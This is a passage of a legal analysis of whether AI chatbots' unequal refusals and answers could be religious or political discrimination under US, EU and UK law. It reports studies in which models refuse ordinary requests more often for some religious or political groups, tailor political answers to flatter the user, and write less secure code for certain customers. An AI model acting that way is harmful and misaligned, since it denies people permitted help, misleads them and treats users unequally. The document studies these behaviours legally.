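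*Behavioral Coherence*, the study in which Llama 3.1 8B answered an abortion survey in the role of different people, shows how several neutral reasons can combine to produce an unequal effect. The model's stated reasons for refusing were that it could not promote abortion, choose stigmatising options or involve a minor. Refusals were most common for personas who were young, less educated, more religious or not white. Protecting minors would be easy to justify, but refusing to choose stigmatising options would be harder, since the survey existed to measure stigma. As in other role-play tests, the refusals don't show how the model treats religious users.

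A paired-prompt test that varies only the user's faith can't detect the effect of a ban on slaughter questions. A claimant would need to know how often the ban stops real requests from each group. Companies rarely record their users' religion, so this evidence would probably have to come from a survey of users or from volunteers who donated their chats.

### How the choice of measure decides the result

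US federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to decide whether a disparity in hiring is large enough to matter. They generally treat a hiring test as having an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, so applying the rule to religion would extend it even in employment. Applying it to a chatbot is only an analogy, and no court has to accept it.

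To make the analogy, treat an answered request as a successful application. If a model refuses one group at rate r₁ and the best-served group at rate r₀, the ratio is:

S = (1 − r₁) / (1 − r₀)

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of conservatives' requests and 3.1% of liberals', or 4.4 times as often. Measured by requests served, S = 86.5/96.9 = 0.89, which passes. Both figures are correct, but a claimant's lawyer would quote the refusal ratio and the company's lawyer would quote S.

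| Comparison | Ratio of refusals | Ratio of requests served | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, conservative and liberal | 4.4 | 0.89 | Passes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, conservative and neutral | 2.1 | 0.85 | Passes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, conservative and liberal | 1.6 | 0.83 | Passes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same groups, Gaza questions only | 1.3 | 0.70 | Fails |
| DeepSeek-R1, code for Falun Gong, against a baseline near zero | Very large | About 0.55 | Fails |

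In the first four rows, the two measures rank the comparisons in opposite orders. Scout looks worst by refusals and best by requests served. This is because S falls below 0.8 only when r₁ is greater than 0.2 + 0.8r₀. If a model answers every request from one group, it can refuse up to 20% of another group's requests and still pass. The four-fifths rule was a practical way to compare hiring rates, which are often low. Chatbots answer most requests, so the rule misses disparities that users would find serious.

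The guidelines partly allow for this, because a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. With thousands of test prompts, statistical significance is easy to reach, so the argument would be about whether a ten-point gap in refusals matters in practice.

The result also depends on which requests are counted. Suppose that questions about ritual slaughter make up 0.5% of Muslim users' requests and 0.01% of other users', and that the model refuses them all. Across all requests, S is 0.995, and the ban's effect looks trivial. But if only questions about preparing meat are counted, and slaughter comes up in 25% of these from Muslims and 1% from others, S falls to 75/99, or 0.76, and the same ban fails. A narrow ban will nearly always pass if a company can average its effect over all requests to its chatbot.

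Someone also has to decide what counts as a refusal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passes easily on first-attempt refusals, with a ratio of about 0.95 or higher between any two ideological groups. If every reply without a usable rating counts as a refusal, the ratio between conservatives and liberals is 53/63, or 0.84. Automated counting can also make more errors for one group than for another. *Refusal Is Not Scored* checked 67 apparent refusals by hand and found that four were real answers, all in the North Korean version of the test.

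The scoring method also affects measurements of political tailoring. Timoneda measured how strongly each system's stance followed the user's identity, first excluding refusals and then scoring each one as a neutral 5 out of 10, which he says is how developers evaluate such answers. For Gemma on climate change, the second method raised the measured effect from 0.20 to 0.69. Gemma had mostly refused sceptics, so the added fives made it appear to tailor its answers to them. The opposite error is also possible, since a system that refuses 80% of users and agrees with the rest would appear not to tailor its answers.

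### Where American law allows the claim

Title VII allows disparate impact claims for religion because the text added in 1991 names it. The Fair Housing Act also allows disparate impact claims, as the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015). It is unsettled whether Title II does, and a federal appeals court avoided deciding the question in *Hardie v. NCAA* (2017). Section 1981 requires intentional discrimination, and California's Unruh Act does too, with limited exceptions. A user of a general chatbot would therefore struggle to bring a disparate impact claim under the best-known laws against discrimination toward customers.

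Washington, D.C., offers one of the clearest routes to a political discrimination claim based on unequal effects. Its Human Rights Act covers party affiliation and prohibits practices that have the "effect or consequence" of violating the act. Seattle's definition of discrimination also refers to effects and covers political ideology. No federal statute on private businesses allows a disparate impact claim for politics.

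### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directed all agencies to give enforcement of disparate impact rules a low priority and to review pending cases and consent judgments that relied on the theory. It also directed the attorney general to repeal or amend such rules for programmes that receive federal money. The order also pushes agencies to ask courts to lift injunctions already won, according to a critique by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Trump's Executive Order*.

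In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the provisions on disparate impact, or unequal effects, from its Title VI rules, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars recipients of federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin, but does not cover religion. Since 2001, private claimants have not been able to sue under it over unequal effects. The change therefore matters mainly to groups whose religion overlaps with ancestry, such as Jews and Sikhs, who might have asked the department to investigate a university's chatbot.

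**Credit.** In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that deleted the "effects test" from its equal credit regulation, effective 21 July. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the statute. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that mortgage lenders gain little from the change because the Fair Housing Act still applies to them. The change matters more for credit cards, personal loans and most car loans.

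**Housing.** HUD (2026) proposed in January to remove its own disparate impact rules. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, points out that courts would have to decide, without an agency test, when such claims can succeed. The proposal can't overturn *Inclusive Communities*, so a tenant turned away by a landlord's chatbot could still sue.

**Employment.** On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) confirms that employees can still bring private claims. The EEOC is preparing to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. In its regulatory agenda, it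 projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

States can still enforce their own laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would do so in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to NFHA (2026), a fair housing group. Texas's AI law, however, provides that disparate impact alone cannot show an intent to discriminate, as K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) explains. Executive Order 14281 also directed the U.S. attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. The Justice Department (2026) has joined xAI's constitutional challenge to Colorado's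 law on algorithmic discrimination.

### Whether the narrower American test will last

The Office of Legal Counsel proposed keeping disparate impact under Title VII only as a way of detecting hidden intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Any alternative the claimant proposed would have to work just as well and cost no more. Almost any safety filter would pass that test, including the ban on questions about slaughter.

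This reading is difficult to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer lost despite a finding that it had not intended to discriminate. According to the opinion, that finding was doubtful because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. The finding may have been doubtful, but the Supreme Court did not rely on that. Congress also chose the word "necessity" in 1991 and made employers prove it, which requires more than showing that a practice is convenient.

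The Supreme Court may still move towards the narrower reading. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it limited a similar effects test in voting law to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Justice Department's opinion on Title VII borrows heavily from that decision. Courts don't have to defer to the opinion, but they could reach the same view.

The opinion is almost entirely about race. It expressly leaves age discrimination aside because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect ground for different treatment. By that logic, D.C.'s effects rule on party affiliation should be less vulnerable than an effects rule on race. Religion is closer to race because courts are very suspicious of any government preference for one faith over another.

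### Indirect discrimination in Europe and the UK

EU Directive 2000/78 defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice that would put people of a particular religion or belief at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify the practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means of achieving it are "appropriate and necessary". Great Britain's Equality Act uses similar wording and applies it to services as well as jobs. Under that Act, an employer or service provider can defend the practice by showing that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

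To decide whether a rule is proportionate, a court considers whether its aim is legitimate, whether the rule serves that aim, and whether a less burdensome rule would do. British courts also weigh the harm to the group against the importance of the aim, and they don't accept saving money as a sufficient aim by itself. A developer could easily show that preventing cruelty to animals is a legitimate aim, but it would have more trouble explaining why its model had to refuse a halal butcher who asked what the law required of him. The ban on answering questions about slaughter would probably fail in Britain unless the developer had evidence that a narrower filter let through requests for help with real cruelty.

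A company might say that its chatbot avoids religion to stay neutral. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted neutrality as a legitimate aim for employers that ban visible religious symbols, but in *WABE* (2021) it required the employer to show a genuine need for the policy and to apply it consistently. A chatbot that explained Christmas customs but declined to explain Eid would fail the consistency requirement.

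British law also suits systems that nobody fully understands. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to be promoted. Older and ethnic minority candidates passed less often, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test disadvantaged the group and that each of them had suffered the same disadvantage, but did not have to explain the reason. A claimant could use the same approach against a model whose refusals fell mainly on Muslims, without identifying the cause in its training.

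A claimant must show that the rule disadvantages a group, not just one person. In 2010 the Court of Appeal rejected an indirect discrimination claim by Nadia Eweida, a British Airways employee who wanted to wear a visible cross, because she had not shown that the rule disadvantaged other Christians. She later won against the United Kingdom in the European Court of Human Rights. A user with an unusual personal philosophy would face the same difficulty. Since 2024, people outside the group have also been able to claim if a rule puts them at substantially the same disadvantage, so a Christian manager who couldn't get an Eid letter for a colleague might have a case.

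A successful claimant may not receive much money. If a British service provider discriminated indirectly but did not intend to, the court must consider other remedies, such as a declaration, before it awards damages.

| Law | Effects claim for religion | Effects claim for politics |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (jobs) | Yes | No |
| Fair Housing Act | Yes | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disputed | No |
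| Title II (hotels, restaurants, entertainment) | Unsettled | No |
| D.C. Human Rights Act | Yes | Yes, for party affiliation |
| Seattle code | Probably | Probably |
| EU Directive 2000/78 (jobs) | Yes | No |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Yes | Only for philosophical beliefs |
| Northern Ireland's 1998 Order | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch General Equal Treatment Act | Yes | Yes |
| French Law 2008-496 | In employment | In employment |

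### The argument over effects-based liability

Effects-based liability suits AI mainly because nobody has to find intent inside a neural network. If the law required intent, a company could avoid liability by never checking how its model treats different groups. Liability for effects gives the company a reason to check, and it is usually the only party able to test and change the model.

Critics reply that unequal effects often have innocent causes, and that a company shouldn't have to defend itself in court whenever two groups' figures differ. Muslim users, for example, may get more refusals partly because they ask about different things. The requirement that plaintiffs name a practice and prove it caused the disparity partly answers this objection. But monitoring effects on real users would still mean recording their religion or politics.

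The more serious objection is that firms will adjust their decisions by group to keep results equal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. An AI company could make the same mistake by telling its model to be more lenient with Muslims. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and argues that even a neutral change is discriminatory if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

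The objection is much stronger for hiring than for chatbots. New Haven had a limited number of promotions, so promoting one candidate meant passing over another. The same is true when a model ranks job applicants. But a chatbot can answer more questions about halal meat without refusing anyone else's, and its developer can narrow the slaughter filter for all users without knowing anyone's faith.

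## Free speech and platform immunity as defences

When a user sues an AI company for discrimination in the United States, it can raise two defences that would rarely help a restaurant. It can argue that the First Amendment, which limits government control over what people say, protects its model's answers and refusals as speech. It can also invoke Section 230, the federal immunity that helped AOL defeat Noah's claim.

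### Whose speech a model's answer might be

The model almost certainly has no free speech rights. In 1983 a federal appeals court observed that a talking cat named Blackie was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*. The serious arguments concern the rights of developers and users.

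Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, first consider whether the First Amendment protects a model's output as the developer's speech. The developer's staff choose the training texts and use human feedback to change the results, much as a newspaper hires reporters and sets rules for them. But the three scholars worry that this argument would protect too much, because a company's hiring and firing also influence what it says, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't protect all of those decisions. The developer's staff have also usually not seen, let alone written, the output a given user receives.

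That doubt matters in a discrimination case. If a developer has decided that its model should not take sides on abortion, a refusal to do so carries out that decision. But nobody chose the result if training on safety examples about hate speech accidentally made the model refuse Muslims more often. A developer that claimed this pattern as its own expression would also be admitting that it meant to treat Muslims differently, and intent is otherwise the hardest thing for American claimants to prove.

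Volokh and colleagues think the argument from users' rights is stronger. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The court relied on the American reader's right to receive the material, not on any right of the foreign government that sent it. By the same reasoning, a state could not stop people reading what a model writes about climate change. People also use models to write, so Volokh and colleagues compare a model to a video camera, which the First Amendment protects because people use it to create their own speech.

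Opponents reply that speech needs a speaker. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the crash of a falling tree does not become speech just because someone hears it. In *Lamont* a person had written the propaganda, but nobody decides what a chatbot will tell its next user. On this view, a chatbot's output is the behaviour of a product, and legislators can regulate it much as they regulate a car's brakes. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, answers that protecting the output is clearly better than letting the government decide what AI may say.

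Even if the users' rights argument is right, it does little to protect a company that has refused to answer someone, because the claimant is then the listener, complaining that he received no answer.

### What courts have ruled about chatbots

The most detailed ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to its chatbots, which played fictional characters. The judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to rely on the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer.

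The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared the chatbots to video-game characters, which the First Amendment protects, but she replied that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

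The ruling was provisional, and no appeals court will now review it. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). As of July 2026, courts had still given no definitive guidance, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. Her case was at an early stage in July.

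Neither case involves discrimination. Garcia complained about what the chatbots had written, whereas a user who has been refused an answer wants the company to produce text it withheld. The Supreme Court's decisions on laws that force people to express a message therefore matter more here, and the Court has been wary of such laws.

### Choosing a message and choosing customers

Massachusetts courts ordered the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade to let a gay group march under its own banner. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the order because a parade is a form of speech and its organisers may choose its content. The court noted that the organisers had not stopped gay people from marching with other groups.

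*303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) applied the same principle to a business that sells to the public. Lorie Smith, a Christian web designer in Colorado, wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Colorado could not force her to make them. Colorado had agreed that each site would be an original, customised piece of expression, and that Smith would serve gay customers who wanted something else. The dissenting justices thought she was still turning people away because of who they were.

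An AI company would struggle to show that its case resembles 303 Creative v. Elenis. Nobody at the company designs each answer, and the majority protected Smith's choice of message, not her choice of customers. Suppose a model writes a cover letter for a Christian but refuses a Muslim who sends the same request. The company can't object to the letter, because it writes the same letter for other people. A paired-prompt test that proves the model refuses users of one religion but not another therefore also undermines the company's claim that it was rejecting a message. The company could also comply with the law by refusing to write cover letters for anyone, so a court would not be forcing it to express anything.

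Older decisions support this reading. The Supreme Court remarked in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" and still be a regulation of hiring rather than speech. In *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973), the Court let a city forbid a newspaper to sort job advertisements into columns for men and women. Layout is normally an editor's choice, but this layout helped employers to discriminate illegally.

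MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, proposes that a company be liable for its chatbot's advice whenever a human who gave the same advice would be, and that it have any free speech defence the human would have. A shop assistant who refused to help Muslims could not defend himself by calling the refusal speech, so under this rule neither could a company whose chatbot refused to help them.

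*Coral Ridge Ministries v. Amazon* (2021) is a better precedent for companies. Amazon let customers choose which charities received its donations, but excluded a Christian ministry that the Southern Poverty Law Center had called a hate group. The ministry sued for religious discrimination under Title II. A federal appeals court held that forcing Amazon to donate would violate the First Amendment, because choosing which causes to support is expressive. An AI company could cite the case if it excluded a church from a programme that gave charities free access. The case would be less helpful in disputes with paying customers, since Amazon had not refused to sell the ministry anything.

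The speech defence is strongest when a company deliberately refuses to produce a message for anyone. If OpenAI decided that ChatGPT would not write campaign leaflets for any party, *Hurley* and *303 Creative* would both support it. They would also support a developer that gave its model a religious outlook. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), which criticises a proposal by the Federal Trade Commission, describes Truthly, a chatbot with an openly Catholic worldview. Truthly's makers very probably have a right to give every user Catholic answers, but that right would not entitle them to turn away Muslim subscribers.

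It is less clear what protects the developer of a model that refuses to write letters about Eid because of an accident in its training. The model refuses everyone who asks, as the bakery would have in *Ashers*, but no person objected to the message. If a claimant argued that the refusals mainly affected Muslims, the developer would have to identify the choice it was defending.

### Insecure code and refused spreadsheets

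Many requests to a model have little to do with opinion, and *FAIR* offers a way to decide whether refusing them is expressive. Law schools had restricted military recruiters' access to their campuses in protest at the armed forces' policy on gay service members. The Supreme Court said the restriction was not inherently expressive, because someone who saw a recruiter interviewing elsewhere would not know the reason unless the school explained it. Similarly, a user whose spreadsheet a model refuses to sort can't tell whether the company disapproves of him, the file was too long or a filter made a mistake.

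Computer code is harder to classify. Several courts have treated source code as speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A claim over DeepSeek-R1's insecure code for Tibetan customers would also concern what the code did, since its hidden flaws conveyed no opinion about Tibet.

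DeepSeek would also struggle to claim free speech protection for itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. It might rely on its American users' right to receive information, but that would be an odd defence against a user who says he received worse code than everyone else.

Companies have a stronger free speech argument when a chatbot gives advice. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors regulated speech when the state applied it to a counsellor who only talked with her clients. A company could therefore argue that a chatbot's medical or financial advice is speech even though it is also a service. But Colorado had restricted one viewpoint, whereas a law that entitles Muslims and Christians to equally good advice doesn't favour any view about what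 the advice should be.

### Political tailoring and the limits of *Moody*

A claim over political tailoring would face a more serious speech defence. A court would have to compare the merits of two political statements to decide whether a conservative got a worse answer about abortion than a liberal did. An order to stop tailoring would also restrict what users can hear, so the company could properly invoke users' rights here. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

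The company's own right to tailor output to users is less certain. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), social media companies challenged Texas and Florida laws that limited how they could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not analysed the full reach of the laws. But a majority said that choosing and arranging posts according to a platform's own standards is expressive. The majority expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour online.

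Justice Barrett went further in a separate opinion, suggesting that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that shows each user whatever it calculates they will like. She also asked whether a human has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are "hateful". In *Garcia*, the Florida judge relied on this passage.

Sycophancy resembles the algorithm in Barrett's first example. When GPT-5.5 gives liberals and conservatives different answers about abortion, as Timoneda found, it is hard to say which answer is OpenAI's opinion. A federal judge in California has taken a similar view of social media feeds for children. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what will interest a user are not protected speech.

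The speech defence would be weaker against a user who had asked for an impartial answer, because a court could compare how balanced his answer was with how balanced other users' answers were, without deciding who is right about an issue such as abortion. The court would still have to judge political content, which American courts avoid where they can.

### What Section 230 covers

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but not Facebook. A separate provision protects services that restrict access to material they consider objectionable, if they do so in good faith. The statute has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and sex trafficking,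 but none for civil rights law.

Courts have applied Section 230 to bar claims of religious discrimination. In 2015 Facebook blocked users in India from seeing the page of Sikhs for Justice, a group that campaigns for an independent Sikh state. The group sued under Title II of the Civil Rights Act. In *Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook* (2015), a federal trial court in California held that blocking a page is a publisher's decision about someone else's content, so Section 230 barred the claim. An appeals court agreed in 2017.

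*Domen v. Vimeo* gives the immunity only limited support, because the final appeal decision did not rely on it. Vimeo, a video site, deleted the account of California pastor James Domen's ministry over videos about changing people's sexual orientation. Domen alleged discrimination by religion and sexual orientation. A trial court in New York applied Section 230, and in 2021 the appeals court at first agreed. It then withdrew its opinion and ruled for Vimeo because Domen had not plausibly alleged discrimination. The final decision therefore rested on the same distinction between a person and a message as *Ashers*.

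### Why a model's own text probably falls outside it

Section 230 immunity does not cover a company's own content, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as its provider. Sikhs for Justice and Domen had posted their own material, but when a chatbot drafts a letter, the company's model writes the text.

A platform may lose its immunity by contributing only a little to what its users post. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing website made users choose from menus to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the site had helped to develop those answers and had no immunity for them. The site kept its immunity for what users wrote in an open text box. A model that composes every sentence contributes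 much more than a menu does. In *Liapes*, the California appeals court likewise denied Facebook immunity for its own advertising tools.

According to Stanford HAI, Justice Gorsuch suggested in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a 2023 case about YouTube's recommendations, that Section 230 probably would not cover generative AI. His remark is not binding, and a company could still argue that a product keeps its immunity if it only pieces together passages from other people's pages, as search engines do with snippets. If an AI search tool showed Muslim users fewer links to news sites, its developer could cite *Sikhs for Justice*.

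The argument for immunity gets weaker as a developer does more post-training. Stanford HAI points out that, strangely, a company might preserve its immunity by doing less to make its model safe. By the same logic, a company that carefully trained its model to treat believers equally would have a weaker claim to immunity than one that did nothing.

A company might instead describe a refusal as restricting access to objectionable material, but no one could have had access to a letter the model never wrote. The company would also have to show good faith, which would be difficult if its model wrote the same letter for users of another religion. The immunity also does not fit a decision to reject a job applicant or borrower, because rejecting someone is not publishing anyone's content.

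The two American defences also conflict. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. A federal appeals court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech under *Moody*, Section 230 does not protect them. An AI company may plead both defences, but the more convincingly it argues that an answer is its own expression, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided it.

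### Recent changes to the immunity

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made Section 230 less useful, even where it applies, by limiting when companies can appeal a denial of immunity. Thousands of plaintiffs had sued Meta over allegedly addictive features of Facebook and Instagram, and Meta appealed as soon as the trial judge denied it full immunity. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms* (FindLaw), the court dismissed the appeal. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so a company must usually wait until the case ends before it can appeal.

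Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that small services will now have to pay to defend lawsuits that Section 230 ultimately bars. The delay in finally deciding immunity could help a discrimination claimant. If the trial judge rejects the immunity, the claimant can seek the company's system prompts, logs and old model versions while the case continues.

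Congress has considered larger changes. In 2023 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but it did not pass. In December 2025 senators from both parties proposed to repeal the section after two years. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 list of exceptions to the section still did not include AI.

### The nearest European equivalents

The EU's Digital Services Act protects companies from liability for information they host for users, if they don't know it is illegal or remove it promptly once they do. As in the United States, this protection is a poor fit for text that a model generates itself. In 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to Techdirt, the court treated the summaries as Google's own content because they made claims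 that appeared in none of the linked sources. The case was about false statements, but a company that is responsible for its model's words could hardly attribute them to a user in a discrimination case.

European law also protects freedom of expression, and the bakery in *Ashers* successfully relied on it. But Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows restrictions that are necessary to protect other people's rights. A company that refused a customer because of his religion would therefore be even less likely to succeed with a free speech defence than in the United States.

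The table gives the likely strength of each American defence.

| Conduct | Free speech | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing one user an ordinary task that the model does for others | Weak | Weak |
| Writing less secure code for certain customers | Weak | Weak |
| Giving some users less accurate advice | Uncertain | Weak |
| Tailoring political answers to the user | Fairly strong, but untested | Weak |
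| Deliberately refusing a message to everyone | Strong | Weak, but seldom needed |
| Refusing a topic to everyone by accident | Uncertain | Weak |
| Blocking or hiding a user's own posts | Strong if the platform applies its own standards | Strong |
| Rejecting job applicants or borrowers | Weak | Weak |

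## Rules written for AI: Texas, Colorado and the federal government

Almost all the laws discussed so far apply to AI companies only because they apply to businesses in general. Some American legislators and officials have also written rules specifically about bias in AI. Several of these rules concern slant in the answers a model gives everyone, rather than discrimination between users.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main concern |
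|---|---|---|
| Texas House Bill 149 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Intentional unequal treatment |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Replaced before it took effect | Unequal treatment and unequal effects in important decisions |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Notice and review of automated decisions |
| Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy statement | Apparently not adopted | Slant |
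| Executive Order 14319 | Applies to federal purchases | Slant |

### The Texas ban on intentional discrimination

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149, 2025) forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". It defines a protected class as people who share a "characteristic, quality, belief, or status" that state or federal civil rights laws protect, and names religion as an example.

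The word "belief" in the Texas law covers only beliefs that another law already protects, so it does not by itself protect political belief. The discrimination must also violate another state or federal law. Suppose a company intentionally made a general chatbot refuse to help a Texan because he mentioned his mosque. He would belong to a protected class, but the attorney general would still have to say which law the company intended to break, and Title II probably doesn't cover chatbots. The attorney general would have an easier case if the system screened job applicants or tenants, because employment and housing laws cover religion. Insurers subject to their own rules on unfair discrimination are exempt, and a federally insured bank complies with the ban if it complies with banking law.

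The Texas act is most useful against developers. To sue Workday, Mobley had to argue that it was acting as an employer's agent. The Texas act applies to developers as well as deployers, and to any company whose product Texans use. A company that deliberately built a hiring tool to reject Muslims would break the act even if it was not an employer's agent.

Few of the differences researchers have measured would meet the intent requirement. Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives more often than liberals, but nothing suggests that Meta intended this. Under the act, a disparate impact is not enough "by itself" to prove intent, so test results could still support other evidence, such as an instruction in the system prompt to be wary of Muslims.

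Users can't sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, except that state licensing agencies can discipline companies already found in violation. Before suing, he must send the company a written notice. He can't sue if the company fixes the problem within 60 days, documents the fix and makes any policy changes needed to prevent a repeat.

If the company does not fix the violation, a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 if it considers the violation curable, or $80,000 to $200,000 if not. A continuing violation carries a penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The act has no rule for counting violations. Because it bans building or deploying a system with discriminatory intent, a court might well treat one biased system as one violation, however many people the system refuses. The 3,000 extra refusals that would cost $12 million under California's Unruh Act could then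 cost as little as $10,000 in Texas. If the company keeps the system running, however, daily penalties could reach up to $14.6 million a year.

The attorney general's power to investigate may matter more to claimants than the penalties. After a complaint through his website, he can demand a description of the training data, the metrics the company uses to evaluate the system and the system's known limitations. A company that had run paired-prompt tests might have to hand over the results. But the act gives this procedure to "consumers", a term that excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context. A rejected job applicant would therefore have trouble using it, although the act's ban fits employment best.

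Under the act, a defendant is also not liable if it discovers a violation through testing, including red teaming, or through feedback from others. The bill as introduced required the defendant to cure the violation as well, but the final text does not. On a literal reading, a company could find that its model discriminated, do nothing about it and escape liability. A court might resist that result, but it would have to restore a condition that the legislature removed.

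This defence fits awkwardly with a ban on intentional discrimination, because a company that meant to discriminate would not need a test to find out. It makes more sense where a manager finds that one employee wrote a discriminatory system prompt. A separate clause protects a defendant when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way, so a developer would not be liable just because an employer had told its model to reject Catholics.

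### The political clause that Texas dropped

State representative Capriglione's first version of the bill, also titled *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, would have protected political views directly. It would have banned developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally results in political viewpoint discrimination". The bill defined this as deliberately restricting what someone can say, or what "expression of another person" they can receive, based "solely" on the restricted person's political beliefs, opinions or affiliation.

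That definition suits social media better than chatbots. A platform's AI that hides a conservative's posts limits his ability to express himself to other people, whereas a model that refuses to answer him withholds its own output, which is doubtful as the expression of "another person". The Florida judge in *Garcia* similarly doubted whether chatbot output is speech at all. The word "solely" would have caused more trouble, because a model that refused conservatives only when they asked about abortion would be reacting to the topic as well as their politics.

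A second clause would have suited chatbot users better. It barred an "interactive computer service" from using AI to restrict or "otherwise discriminate against a user based on the user's political speech". A user who was refused after writing "as a conservative" could have argued that the phrase was political speech and that the service had discriminated against him for it. The clause excluded illegal speech, threats and obscenity, among other things. It also covered removing, demonetising and "de-boosting" users, so it would have met the same First Amendment objections as the Texas social media law in *Moody*.

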